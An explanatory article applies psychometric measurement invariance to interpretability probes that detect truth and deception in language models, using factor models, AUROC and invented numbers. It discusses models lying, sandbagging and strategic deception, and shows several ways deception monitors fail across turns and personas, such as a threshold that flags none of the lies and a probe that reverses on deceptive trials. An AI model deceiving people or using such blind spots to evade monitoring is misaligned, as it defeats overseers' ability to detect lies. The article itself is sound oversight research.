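# Testing whether interpretability probes measure the same construct across conversational contexts

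## Probes and the question of comparable readings

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes while producing its next word. A truth probe converts those numbers into a score for a statement. The score is higher when the activity resembles what the model produced for true statements in the probe's training data. The method takes little compute, and it might catch a lie that looks ordinary in the transcript.

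Suppose a user asks a chatbot a factual question in the first turn of a conversation, and a truth probe gives the answer a score of 2.0. At turn 40, after an argument and some role-play, the user asks another question and the answer again scores 2.0. A reviewer might conclude that the model is equally sure of both answers. That could be right, but long conversations might also raise every score by a point, whatever the statement, in which case the model is less sure of the later answer. The reviewer can't tell which is true from the two scores alone. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires, and they use the term "measurement invariance" for the property that makes such comparisons valid.

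### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model computes an update and adds it to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation, written h. Each layer also draws in information from earlier tokens, so the activations for a sentence depend on its context, which is all the input before it, including the system prompt, the persona and the previous turns. The same sentence therefore produces different activations at turn 1 and turn 40.

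A linear probe computes

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of learned weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single learned number. The product w·h measures how far the activation lies along the direction w, and b decides where zero falls. The score s for one statement in one context is a reading. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which describes probes for detecting sabotage and deception, uses a slight variant that divides w·h by the typical length of the activations at that layer, calculated once over 512 training examples. After training nothing in the formula moves, so a frozen probe does the same arithmetic at turn 40 as at turn 1.

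There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression gives each training example a label y of +1 or −1 and picks the w and b that minimise the average loss, log(1 + e^(−y·s)). A score s of 2 gives a loss of about 0.13 if the label is +1 and about 2.13 if it is −1, so the fit favours scores whose sign matches the label. The choice of positive class is a convention, and in *Telling FIBS* a high score means falsehood.

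The other method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the difference as w. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why this can be the better choice. If the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference. The resulting direction separates the training data well but is not the truth direction. The difference of means avoids the tilt when the other feature varies independently of truth. In their experiments the two methods were about equally accurate, but the difference of means found directions with more causal influence on the model's output. They also give a version that restores a tilt, using the covariance of the training data, but it is meant for test data drawn from the same distribution,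 and activations from the fortieth turn of a conversation may not be.

### Ranking and raising an alarm

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every reading or doubling them all doesn't change it.

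Acting on a probe also requires a threshold, a score above which the system raises an alarm. The threshold is usually set on harmless data, at a level that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. A good AUROC does not guarantee good detection at that threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using AI agents, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

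*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a starker case from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open-weight models. The benchmark's standard threshold is set so that a probe flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests had shown that it does know. A probe at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generally scores these lies higher than the honest answers, but flags none of them at the standard threshold. The threshold was set on one kind of text and applied to another, although nobody had established that readings from the two were comparable.

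### Truth, belief, lying and deception

Marks and Tegmark restrict truth to factuality, so "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false whatever anyone thinks. A model's belief is harder to define, because a model will assert different things in different roles. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use a default belief, which is what the ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They checked it by sampling five answers to each question and dropped questions the assistant got factually wrong. Belief and truth therefore coincide by design in their data, and a probe that performs well on those data could be tracking either one.

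Von Klinski and colleagues follow the philosopher Don Fallis in defining lying as stating something one believes to be false. By this definition, a model that invents a citation but "believes" it is real is mistaken but isn't lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term strategic deception for systematic attempts to give another party a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A model can do this without lying, by choosing which true statements to mention. A chatbot that plays a flat-earther on request contradicts its default belief without necessarily trying to fool anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as lying because the user sees the same false content either way, whereas Smith and colleagues think it unclear whether role-play is strategic deception. The latter also point out that a prompt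 can change what a model believes instead of making it lie, in which case a transcript labeled dishonest would be honest.

A probe's training data is narrower than any of these ideas. Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt a set of earlier probes and described the training data of each. The table lists five of them. The last column is an interpretation of the label, not the developers' own description.

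| Probe | Contrast in the training data | What the label follows |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe on simple facts | True and false statements about cities and Spanish words, some of them negated | Factual truth |
| Instructed-honesty probe | The same true science facts after an instruction to be honest or to be dishonest | The instruction |
| Role-play deception probe | A character with an incentive to tell the truth or to deceive | The character's honesty |
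| Paired-response lie detector | Replies that repeat or contradict information in an identical prompt | Agreement with the prompt |
| Single-pair probe | "Yes" or "no" after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" | One word of self-description |

A "truth probe" has usually learned from whether short statements are factually true, and a "deception probe" from instructions or assigned roles. None of the five training sets shows a model deceiving someone for its own purposes. In the instructed-honesty probe's training data, every statement is true and only the instruction before it differs. The probe's labels therefore describe the context, which makes them a poor basis for readings meant to be compared across contexts.

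### How truth probes developed

Classifiers trained on hidden layers became popular in the mid-2010s, when researchers used them to check whether a network's activations carried information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019 and warn that the mere presence of information in a network must be interpreted with care. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear probes to the layers of image-recognition models and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network without disturbing it. The analogy is good but leaves out calibration. Each probe had its own weights, fitted to its own layer, and they compared only error rates between layers, so a score from one probe did not need to mean the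 same as a score from another.

Researchers began probing language models for truth in the early 2020s. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels. The method answers each yes-or-no question both ways and assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". It then searches for a direction that makes two quantities small. Minimizing the first, (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², pushes the probabilities to sum to one. Minimizing the second, the square of the smaller probability, discourages assigning 50% to both answers. The method's accuracy averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers.

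In one experiment, Burns and colleagues placed several wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging evidence that a probe can stay accurate in a misleading context, but it does not show that the scores were on a common scale. Before fitting the probe, the researchers subtracted the average activation separately for each prompt format, which removed any constant offset between formats. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that an unsupervised probe may find a direction that represents some other prominent feature instead of the intended knowledge.

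In October 2023 Marks and Tegmark returned to labeled data, using very simple statements. They found that true and false statements separate along straight lines in the activations of LLaMA-2 models, and that the lines for different topics often but not always agree. Statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) later built a toy model that shows one way such a direction can arise. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so tracking truth helps a model predict the text that follows. If large models acquire their truth directions this way, one would expect the surrounding text to affect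 those directions.

The first deception probes soon followed. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the single-pair probe in 2024, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained theirs on dishonest instructions and role-play in 2025. In 2026, von Klinski and colleagues cited work showing that representations of truth depend on context and can change substantially during a conversation.

### Measurement invariance

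The standard definition in words comes from Horn and McArdle, whom Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, quote: invariance is the question of whether observations made under different conditions "yield measures of the same attribute". The formal version is

P(X | ξ, G) = P(X | ξ)

X stands for the observed scores, ξ (xi) for the quantity they are supposed to measure, and G for the group or condition. Psychologists call ξ a latent variable because they can't observe it directly and have to infer it from the scores. The equation means that once ξ is known, also knowing G doesn't help predict X. D'Urso, De Roover and colleagues (2021), in *Scale length does matter*, give the same equation with a different letter and explain that a person's score should depend on the underlying construct and not on the person's group.

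A depression questionnaire shows how this can fail. The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale has 20 items, including "I had crying spells", each scored from 0 to 3 by how often it applied in the past week. Carleton, Thibodeau and colleagues (2013), in *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale*, pooled answers from more than 4,600 people and compared how men and women with similar total scores responded to each item. The crying item inflated women's scores, which the researchers attribute to norms about showing emotion, not to a difference in depression. An equally depressed woman and man can therefore get different totals, and if their totals are equal, the man may well be more depressed. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, meaning that people in two groups respond differently to an item even when they have the same level of the latent variable.

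Under the equation, the questionnaire could be invariant even if women were more depressed than men on average, provided that the whole difference in scores came from the difference in depression. Leitgöb and colleagues stress this distinction between comparable and equal scores, and they note that without invariance, groups with different true values can get equal scores. That is the worry about the two readings of 2.0. For a probe, X is the reading, G is the context, and ξ might be the model's belief that a statement is true. A conversation may change that belief, and an invariant probe's reading should change with it. The probe would fail if its reading changed when the belief had not, or stayed the same when the belief had changed. Psychometricians split invariance into three levels, configural, metric and scalar, and only the scalar level allows a comparison of absolute scores.

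### Turns, personas and deployment

Three comparisons matter most for probes. The first is between early and late turns of a conversation. CLOSER's *Measurement invariance* illustrates a similar problem with anxiety questions asked in 1950 and again in 2010, when the same wording may no longer mean the same thing. The second is between personas. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the view that language models infer and simulate many characters, including the helpful assistant, so a probe fitted to the assistant's activations may receive quite different ones when the model plays another character. The third is between test and deployment, where a developer sets a threshold on test prompts and then applies it to live traffic. These comparisons can overlap. Von Klinski and colleagues note that models often drift into strange personas during long conversations,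 so late turns may differ from early ones in persona as well.

Checking that the probe is accurate in each context is not enough to answer all three questions. In an invented example, true statements score between 1 and 3 at turn 1, and false ones between −3 and −1. At turn 40 every score is four points higher, so true statements score between 5 and 7 and false ones between 1 and 3. The AUROC is 1 at both turns, but a score of 2 indicates a true statement at turn 1 and a false one at turn 40. An alarm that goes off below zero would catch every false statement at turn 1 and none at turn 40. Training a new probe for each context makes the accuracy check even weaker, because two accurate probes can use quite different directions.

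Computing a single AUROC over pooled contexts does not help if truth is correlated with context, because the probe may be separating the contexts instead of true from false answers. Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on true answers given under an assistant prompt and false answers given under personas such as a flat-earther. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructed-honesty probe scored 0.862. When both kinds of answer were placed under the persona prompt, it scored 0.438. This change also made the true answers less likely and less consistent with the prompt, which may also have contributed to the drop, but the 0.862 could still have come largely from the difference in prompts.

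In human testing, a test can be accurate even when some of its items are biased. *Revisiting the Geriatric Depression Scale* examined a ten-item screening test and found that women endorsed "feel like crying" much more readily than equally depressed men. Three other items also showed a meaningful bias by sex. The test still detected depression about equally well in both sexes, with an AUROC of 0.856 for men and 0.817 for women. Accuracy differed more between settings, with an AUROC of 0.861 in the community and 0.695 in clinics. The study attributes this difference to the kinds of depression found in each population rather than to the measure, although eight of the ten items also showed bias by setting. A fall in a probe's AUROC between turn 1 and turn 40 would be similarly ambiguous, because the statements late in the conversation might be harder to tell apart even if the probe worked exactly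 as before.

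## Configural, metric and scalar invariance written for probes

Psychometricians distinguish a real difference between groups from a change in the measure by writing an equation for the scores and estimating its parameters in each group. This requires more than one measure of the same thing. A researcher could get these by applying several probes to the same statements or one probe to several statements.

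### The factor model

The standard equation, for case i in group g, is

x_ig = τ_g + Λ_g η_ig + ε_ig

A case may be a person or, with probes, a statement. The observed scores x come from several indicators, measures that the researcher assumes depend on the same latent variable η (eta). In an example from Leitgöb and colleagues, η is a person's attitude towards immigration, and the indicators are how far they agree, on a seven-point scale, that their country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. The loadings Λ (lambda) give the change in each score when η rises by one unit. The intercepts τ (tau) give the expected scores when η is zero, and ε (epsilon) is what remains, including random error and anything peculiar to one indicator.

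For a single probe the equation reduces to x = τ + λη + ε. The loading λ and the intercept τ describe how the score depends on the construct, which includes how the language model encodes the construct in its activations. The probe's own formula, s = w·h + b, has a similar form, but w and b only turn an activation into a score, and they never change in a frozen probe. If the model encodes truth half as strongly at turn 40, the loading falls by half even though the probe is the same.

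To estimate these quantities, researchers work from what the equation implies about the scores. Write α for the mean of η in a group, ψ (psi) for its variance, and θ_j (theta) for the variance of what remains in indicator j. Then

mean of x_j = τ_j + λ_j·α

variance of x_j = λ_j²·ψ + θ_j

covariance of x_j and x_k = λ_j·λ_k·ψ

A covariance measures how much two scores rise and fall together. The last line follows from the model's assumption that the indicators have nothing in common except η. Researchers calculate the means, variances and covariances in each group, then look for the loadings, intercepts and other quantities that best reproduce them.

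Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, connected this model to the general definition of invariance, which he credited to Mellenbergh. He stressed that testing the higher levels of invariance requires the means as well as the covariances. This is because the intercepts in the equations above appear only in the means.

### What each level permits

Each level of invariance requires more of these quantities to be equal across groups. Leitgöb and colleagues list the comparisons each level permits. The last column below applies their list to a set of statements scored at turn 1 and turn 40.

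| Level | What must be equal | Comparison it permits | Example with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators depend on which latent variable | None | None |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Covariances and regression slopes | Whether belief varies more from statement to statement at turn 40 |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average latent values | Whether the model is less sure of the statements on average at turn 40 |
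| Residual | The residual variances θ as well | No further comparison of latent values | Whether equal beliefs trigger an alarm equally often |

Temperature scales show the difference between the metric and scalar levels. Celsius and kelvin share a unit but have different zeros, so a rise of ten degrees is the same on both scales, but a reading of 20 is a very different temperature on each.

Meredith called the scalar level "strong" and the residual level "strict". Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip the residual level because it doesn't affect comparisons of latent averages, but Wu, Li and Zumbo consider it necessary for constructs to be comparable. Meredith wanted the residual level for fairness in hiring and admissions, because if a test is noisier for one group, equally qualified people from the two groups have different chances of passing.

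The same argument applies to a probe with an alarm. Suppose a statement's expected reading is one point below the alarm level in both contexts, and the errors are normally distributed. The statement sets off the alarm about 2% of the time if the residual standard deviation is 0.5, and about 16% of the time if it is 1.0. This difference matters for a monitoring system that acts on single readings, though a researcher who compares averages over hundreds of statements can ignore it.

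Meredith also suggested that bias arises because most tests pick up minor influences besides the one they are meant to measure. If groups differ on a minor influence, the item looks biased. Suppose a truth probe responds mainly to truth but also has a loading of 0.3 on how predictable the wording is. If a long conversation makes every statement one unit more predictable, the readings rise by 0.3 with no change in belief. An analysis that includes only belief will record this rise as a higher intercept.

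Invariance between two groups also does not guarantee invariance between subgroups within them. In Meredith's example, a test is invariant between the sexes but not when researchers also divide each sex by age. Similarly, a probe could be invariant between early and late turns on average, even though its readings drift up under one persona and down under another.

### Testing the levels

Researchers test the levels in order by fitting nested models, each adding constraints to the one before. The configural model lets every group have its own loadings and intercepts. The metric model forces the loadings to be equal across groups, and the scalar model also forces the intercepts to be equal. If the added constraints make the fit much worse, researchers reject that level. Vandenberg and Lance (2000), in *A Review and Synthesis of the Measurement Invariance Literature*, call invariance a logical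 prerequisite for comparing groups and propose a standard sequence of tests. They found that organisational researchers rarely ran any.

The traditional measure of fit is chi-square, which grows with the gap between the observed means and covariances and those the model implies. If the added constraints are true, the increase in chi-square follows a known distribution, with one degree of freedom for each constraint.

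In Meredith's data, for example, 86 women and 71 men, aged about 53, took twelve cognitive tests. A model with equal loadings and equal residual variances, but with some intercepts free to differ by sex, fit well, with a chi-square of 143.27 on 129 degrees of freedom. Forcing the intercepts to be equal added eight constraints and raised the chi-square by 47.78, to 191.05 on 137 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would produce an increase above 15.5 only one time in twenty. So women and men with the same underlying abilities had different expected scores on some of the tests. Meredith attributed the gap on a test of general information to the men's greater education.

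Meredith also pooled the data from the two sexes. A model of the pooled data required a fourth factor to fit well, and Meredith found this factor "essentially uninterpretable unless one knows that it represents sex differences". Similarly, if researchers pool probe readings from several contexts, one of the factors they find may simply reflect differences between the contexts.

A practical weakness of chi-square is that it grows with sample size. A discrepancy that adds 5 to chi-square with 500 statements adds about 50 with 5,000. With two constraints the usual cut-off is 5.99, so the same small discrepancy passes in the smaller study and fails in the larger one. This matters for probes because researchers can easily generate thousands of statements.

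Many researchers therefore use the comparative fit index, or CFI:

CFI = 1 − (χ²_model − df_model) / (χ²_null − df_null)

The null model assumes that the indicators are unrelated, df stands for degrees of freedom, and a CFI near 1 means a good fit. By a common convention, a researcher accepts the added constraints if CFI falls by no more than about 0.01. This convention comes from simulations, in which the researcher knows what has changed. *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (Chen, 2007) reports two such studies, in which CFI was about equally sensitive to changes in loadings, intercepts and residual variances. The standardized root mean square residual, another fit index, was more sensitive to changes in loadings. *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (Meade, Johnson and Braddy) reports that, in simulated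 data that lacked invariance, indices like CFI depended much less on sample size than chi-square did and were better at detecting the lack of invariance.

The choice of criterion may still affect the conclusion. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) reviewed published tests and found that the vast majority relied on fit indices of this kind, and that studies reporting these indices tended to reach higher levels of invariance. There is also little reason to assume that a cut-off developed for questionnaires suits probe readings.

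Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, objects that researchers often fail to test the configural model properly, although the metric and scalar tests depend on it. With three indicators they can't test it. Three indicators have three variances and three covariances, which makes six numbers. The one-factor model also has six unknowns: two free loadings (the researcher sets the third to 1 to fix the unit), a latent variance and three residual variances. It therefore reproduces almost any set of results exactly. A fourth indicator raises the count to ten numbers and eight unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom in each group. A researcher who wants evidence that several probes measure one thing therefore needs at least four of them.

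Full invariance is uncommon in survey data. Putnick and Bornstein found that about a third of tests reported partial invariance, in which only some loadings or intercepts are equal. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, compared mood ratings from Minnesota and China and accepted either full or partial invariance as sufficient for a common scale. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, the usual minimum is two indicators with equal loadings and intercepts. A few studies have found this insufficient, but a detailed simulation in 2019 found that it works under a range of conditions. The researcher still has to know which two indicators have equal loadings and intercepts.

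### Two ways to arrange probe data

One design treats statements as the cases, probes as the indicators and contexts as the groups. A researcher might take 500 factual statements, half of them true, and add each one to separate copies of the same conversation, once at turn 1 and once at turn 40. Four truth probes score every statement. The latent variable is whatever the probes have in common, which the researcher hopes is the model's belief that the statement is true. This design tests whether the relationships among the probes stay the same across contexts.

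The probes may not all measure the same construct. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) found that different deception probes detect distinct semantic properties, so a set of them could fail at the configural level in every context. Probes matched to a known type of deception often outperformed the baseline, so this variety may help detection even though it complicates measurement.

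The ordinary multigroup model requires the groups to be independent samples, but here the same 500 statements appear at both turns. If one probe scores negated statements too high for their truth value, it will probably do so at both turns, and an analysis that treats the turns as separate samples will count that error as two independent pieces of evidence.

A longitudinal model handles this by giving each statement one row with eight scores, four from each turn. It has two latent variables, belief at turn 1 and belief at turn 40, and lets them correlate. It also lets each probe's residual at turn 1 correlate with its residual at turn 40. The researcher then tests equal loadings and intercepts across turns as before. The correlation between the two latent variables shows whether statements that rank high on belief at turn 1 also tend to rank high at turn 40.

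The other arrangement uses a single probe, with conversations as the cases and statements as the indicators. A researcher might collect 200 conversations and insert the same ten statements into each, again on separate copies. The groups could be early and late turns, or two personas. This arrangement tests whether the probe treats all the statements alike when the context changes. If the reading for "I am a human being" rises under a persona by more than the other nine readings would predict, that statement shows differential item functioning.

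This design needs variation between conversations within each group. If every conversation begins with the same system prompt and nothing else, the model produces the same activations for a given statement every time, so a factor model has no variation to analyse. The early group therefore needs to use different opening messages or start after several turns.

The latent variable in this design is also a property of the conversation, and it may not be belief. Suppose that in conversation i the reading for statement j is a_i + b_i·y_j plus error, where y_j is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. If conversations differ in a_i, all ten readings rise and fall together and every loading has the same sign. If they differ in b_i, the readings for true statements move in one direction and those for false statements in the other, so the loadings have opposite signs. A researcher who uses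 only true statements can't tell a rise in all readings from a wider gap between true and false statements.

### An example with three probes

Suppose three probes score the same statements at turn 1, with loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 and a latent variance of 1. The covariance between any two probes is the product of their loadings and the latent variance. At turn 40, probe 2's loading falls to 0.2 and nothing else changes.

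| Pair of probes | Covariance at turn 1 | Covariance at turn 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

From turn 1 to turn 40, both covariances that involve probe 2 fall to a quarter of their value, while the covariance between probes 1 and 3 stays the same. The ratio of probe 2's loading to probe 1's equals the covariance of probes 2 and 3 divided by that of probes 1 and 3, which is 0.48/0.60 = 0.8 at turn 1 and 0.12/0.60 = 0.2 at turn 40. With enough statements, the test of metric invariance will fail, and the pattern of covariances suggests that probe 2's loading is the one that changed.

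That diagnosis depends on which probe sets the unit. If the researcher fixes probe 2's loading at 1 at both turns, the loadings at turn 1 become 1.25, 1 and 0.75, with a latent variance of 0.64. At turn 40 they become 5, 1 and 3, with a latent variance of 0.04. These numbers reproduce the table exactly, but probes 1 and 3 now seem to have become four times as sensitive, while the differences in belief have almost disappeared. A change in one probe is the simpler explanation, because the alternative requires two probes to change by exactly the same factor. This argument is weaker if probes 1 and 3 share a layer and training data, because anything that affects one would probably affect the other.

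Changes in intercepts similarly show up in the probes' mean readings. If the average belief rises by 0.5 and the loadings keep their turn 1 values, the mean readings of the three probes rise by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If only probe 2's intercept rises by 0.5, its mean reading rises by 0.5 and the other two don't change.

### Changes that the factor model misses

Readings from a single probe don't determine the parameters that invariance tests compare. In one context, the readings provide only a mean and a variance, but the model has five unknowns: the loading, the intercept, the residual variance, and the mean and variance of the latent variable. Even if the researcher knows that the latent variance is 1, a reading variance of 1.5 is equally consistent with a loading of 1 and a residual variance of 0.5, or a loading of 0.5 and a residual variance of 1.25.

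Adding probes doesn't help if all their loadings change by the same factor. If the three loadings fall by half, to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the covariances become 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12. The original loadings with a latent variance of 0.25 give the same covariances. So the covariances can't show whether the model's beliefs about which statements are true have become less certain or are encoded more weakly in the directions that the probes read.

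Intercepts have the same problem. Raising them by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 changes the means exactly as raising the average belief by one unit would, because these shifts are proportional to the loadings. If every intercept rose by 1.0 instead, the means would not quite fit a change in belief, and a large enough sample would reveal the difference. But if the probes all have similar loadings, even equal shifts are hard to distinguish from a change in belief.

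The most troubling case is when all the loadings change sign. Every covariance stays the same, because each depends on the product of two loadings and the sign changes cancel. If the latent variable's mean is zero, the probes' mean scores don't change either. The factor model would then fit with perfect invariance even though every probe scored false statements above true ones.

Reversals do happen, at least between datasets. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* tested probes on five models with one to nine billion parameters. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from their own training dataset. But probes trained on role-playing scored 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. These probes generally ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones, which could be detected only by using the labels.

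Repeating the statements in both contexts would give some warning of a reversal, since the latent variable at turn 1 would correlate negatively with the one at turn 40. But the correlation would also be negative if the model had actually come to believe the opposite of what it believed before.

A measure can pass the scalar test and still be biased, a subtler problem that Meredith identified. For example, a context could double a probe's response to some quirk of wording without changing its response to truth. The factor model would show a larger residual variance, just as it would if the statements' wording had become more varied.

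### Labels and anchor items

A researcher can remove much of this ambiguity by using statements whose standing is already known. Let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and write the expected reading in context g as

E[s | y, g] = a_g + b_g·y

Here a_g is the midpoint between the average reading for true statements and the average for false ones, and b_g is half the gap between them. They correspond to the intercept and the loading, with the known label in place of the latent variable. In the earlier invented example, true statements averaged 2 and false ones −2 at turn 1, and these averages rose to 6 and 2 at turn 40. So a_g rose from 0 to 4 while b_g stayed at 2. By analogy with the factor model, the example has metric but not scalar invariance.

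The labelled equation works with one probe, and it distinguishes cases that can't be told apart from the covariances. When a probe responds half as strongly to truth, b_g halves. When all its readings drift upwards, a_g rises. When the probe reverses, b_g becomes negative.

The equation also shows what AUROC depends on. If readings for true and false statements follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, then

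AUROC = Φ(√2·b_g/σ_g)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The midpoint a_g doesn't appear, so only the ratio of b_g to σ_g matters. With both equal to 1, the AUROC is about 0.92. It falls to about 0.76 if b_g drops to 0.5, and to the same value if σ_g rises to 2.

Researchers can estimate the equation with an ordinary regression of the reading on the label, the context, and the product of label and context. The coefficient on context measures the change in a_g, and the coefficient on the product measures the change in b_g. This closely resembles a method that Leitgöb and colleagues describe for questionnaires, in which an item's score depends on both the latent variable and the group. If the group has its own effect, the item shows uniform differential item functioning, meaning the same shift at every latent level. The basic version of the method assumes equal loadings, so detecting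 a change in slope requires adding the product term. If statements are repeated, the regression also needs a term for each statement, or standard errors that allow for the repetition.

The labels record factual truth, so b_g will fall if a conversation persuades the model that a false statement is true, even if the probe is an invariant measure of belief. A change in b_g is evidence against the probe only if the model's beliefs about those statements stayed the same.

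This is why psychometricians use anchor items, which they assume stay at the same level on the construct. Two anchors at different known levels are enough to set the zero and the unit, as freezing and boiling water do for a thermometer. With more anchors, the researcher can check whether they agree. For a truth probe, the anchors might be simple facts that nobody in the conversation has disputed, such as the number of days in a week. But if all the anchors' readings shift together, the researcher can't tell from the readings alone whether the model or the measure changed.

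### Applications to language models

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for evaluating claims about circuits, comes close to applying this hierarchy to interpretability. A circuit is a set of components in a neural network that supposedly carries out one computation, and its faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that it reproduces. Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* uses the factor equation above and defines the configural, metric and scalar levels for faithfulness scores. Its example compares scores of 0.85 on two tasks, identifying who receives an object in a sentence and matching verbs to subjects. If 0.85 is easier to achieve on one task, the equal scores don't show that the circuits are equally good.

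The framework's test is much weaker than the theory it cites. It compares the ranking of circuits across tasks or types of prompt and treats a rank correlation above 0.9 as strong invariance that makes comparisons between groups valid. But a rank correlation doesn't change when every score in one group rises by the same amount, so it can equal 1 even when scalar invariance fails completely. The framework also checks for differential item functioning, which it treats as the test of whether absolute scores are comparable, and calls for investigation if more than 20% of items are flagged.

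Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* acknowledges that full invariance testing would be "a substantial undertaking" for these measures. It suggests instead measuring an untrained copy of each model and comparing how far each trained model exceeds its own baseline. Subtracting a baseline can correct for different zero points, but not for different units. It would also do little for a comparison between turn 1 and turn 40, because the trained model is the same at both turns. The page says comparisons between models need at least metric invariance. That is enough for comparing slopes, but Leitgöb and colleagues require scalar invariance for comparing averages.

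Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* requires two practical checks. A classifier trained on one model should work better than chance on another, and average scores should not differ significantly between prompt templates. A small study can pass the template check because it has too little data to detect a difference, and a good measure can fail it if the templates really do differ on the construct.

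Other researchers have applied invariance testing to language models' questionnaire answers. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, uses Meredith's definition and compares factor loadings on a personality test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) says researchers must show scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answer categories, before they can interpret comparisons between groups.

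The workflow requires an invariance test whenever a researcher wants to interpret a difference in scores as a real difference in the construct. By this rule, a reviewer needs the test before concluding from readings at turn 1 and turn 40 that a model has become less sure of its answers. However, the workflow also treats comparisons between different prompts for the same model as a matter of reliability and stability, which suggests that the two turns might not need an invariance test.

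As of December 2026, no published study appears to fit a multigroup factor model to probe readings. Experiments on probes mostly report accuracy, AUROC or average scores, sometimes for the same probe in several contexts. Calling one of those results a success or failure of metric or scalar invariance is therefore an interpretation, based on what the result implies about a_g and b_g.

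## Whether the probe tracks the same variable under a persona or an instruction to deceive

For a single probe, configural invariance means that the reading depends on truth in every context. The labelled equation, a_g + b_g·y, can't test this because truth is its only variable. If the probe instead follows some other property that all true answers share at turn 1, the equation will fit the turn 1 readings just as well.

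### Variables that usually agree with truth

When a chatbot answers a factual question correctly, it is normally also giving the answer its task calls for, stating what its assistant persona believes and following its instructions. The correct answer also tends to be the more likely text. A probe trained on such answers could therefore learn any of these four properties instead of truth, and it would still look like a truth probe on similar test data.

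An answer can be false and still fit the model's instructions, its persona or the preceding text. A sales chatbot may have instructions to deny a product's defect, and a model playing a medieval physician will recommend bleeding for a fever. Several wrong answers in a row make another one more likely. A correct answer can also break an instruction about format.

Von Klinski and colleagues measured the overlap between truth and likelihood in pairs of answers. In each pair, the ordinary assistant wrote a correct answer and a persona with mistaken beliefs wrote a false one. The correct answers had an average log-likelihood of −1.68, and the false ones −3.35. The correct answer was more likely in 83.1% of pairs, so a "truth probe" that measured only likelihood would look fairly good on these data.

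### Perfect aliasing

The prescribed answer is the easiest of these variables to study, because an experimenter can set it exactly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the model answers with a letter, and each prompt supplies a new code for which letter means 0 and which means 1. This stops a probe from succeeding by reading which letter the model is about to write.

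1. On every ally trial, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same.
2. A fitting procedure sees only activations and labels. If a researcher uses ally trials alone to fit one probe to the true bit and another to the prescribed answer, the result is the same probe twice.
3. On every rival trial, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit.
4. A score that follows the prescribed answer therefore ranks rival trials in the reverse order of truth, whether or not the activations also contain the truth.

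A truth probe that scores below chance on a deceptive model may have been measuring the prescribed answer all along, so its score doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu calls it perfect aliasing when two labels agree on every example in the fitting data.

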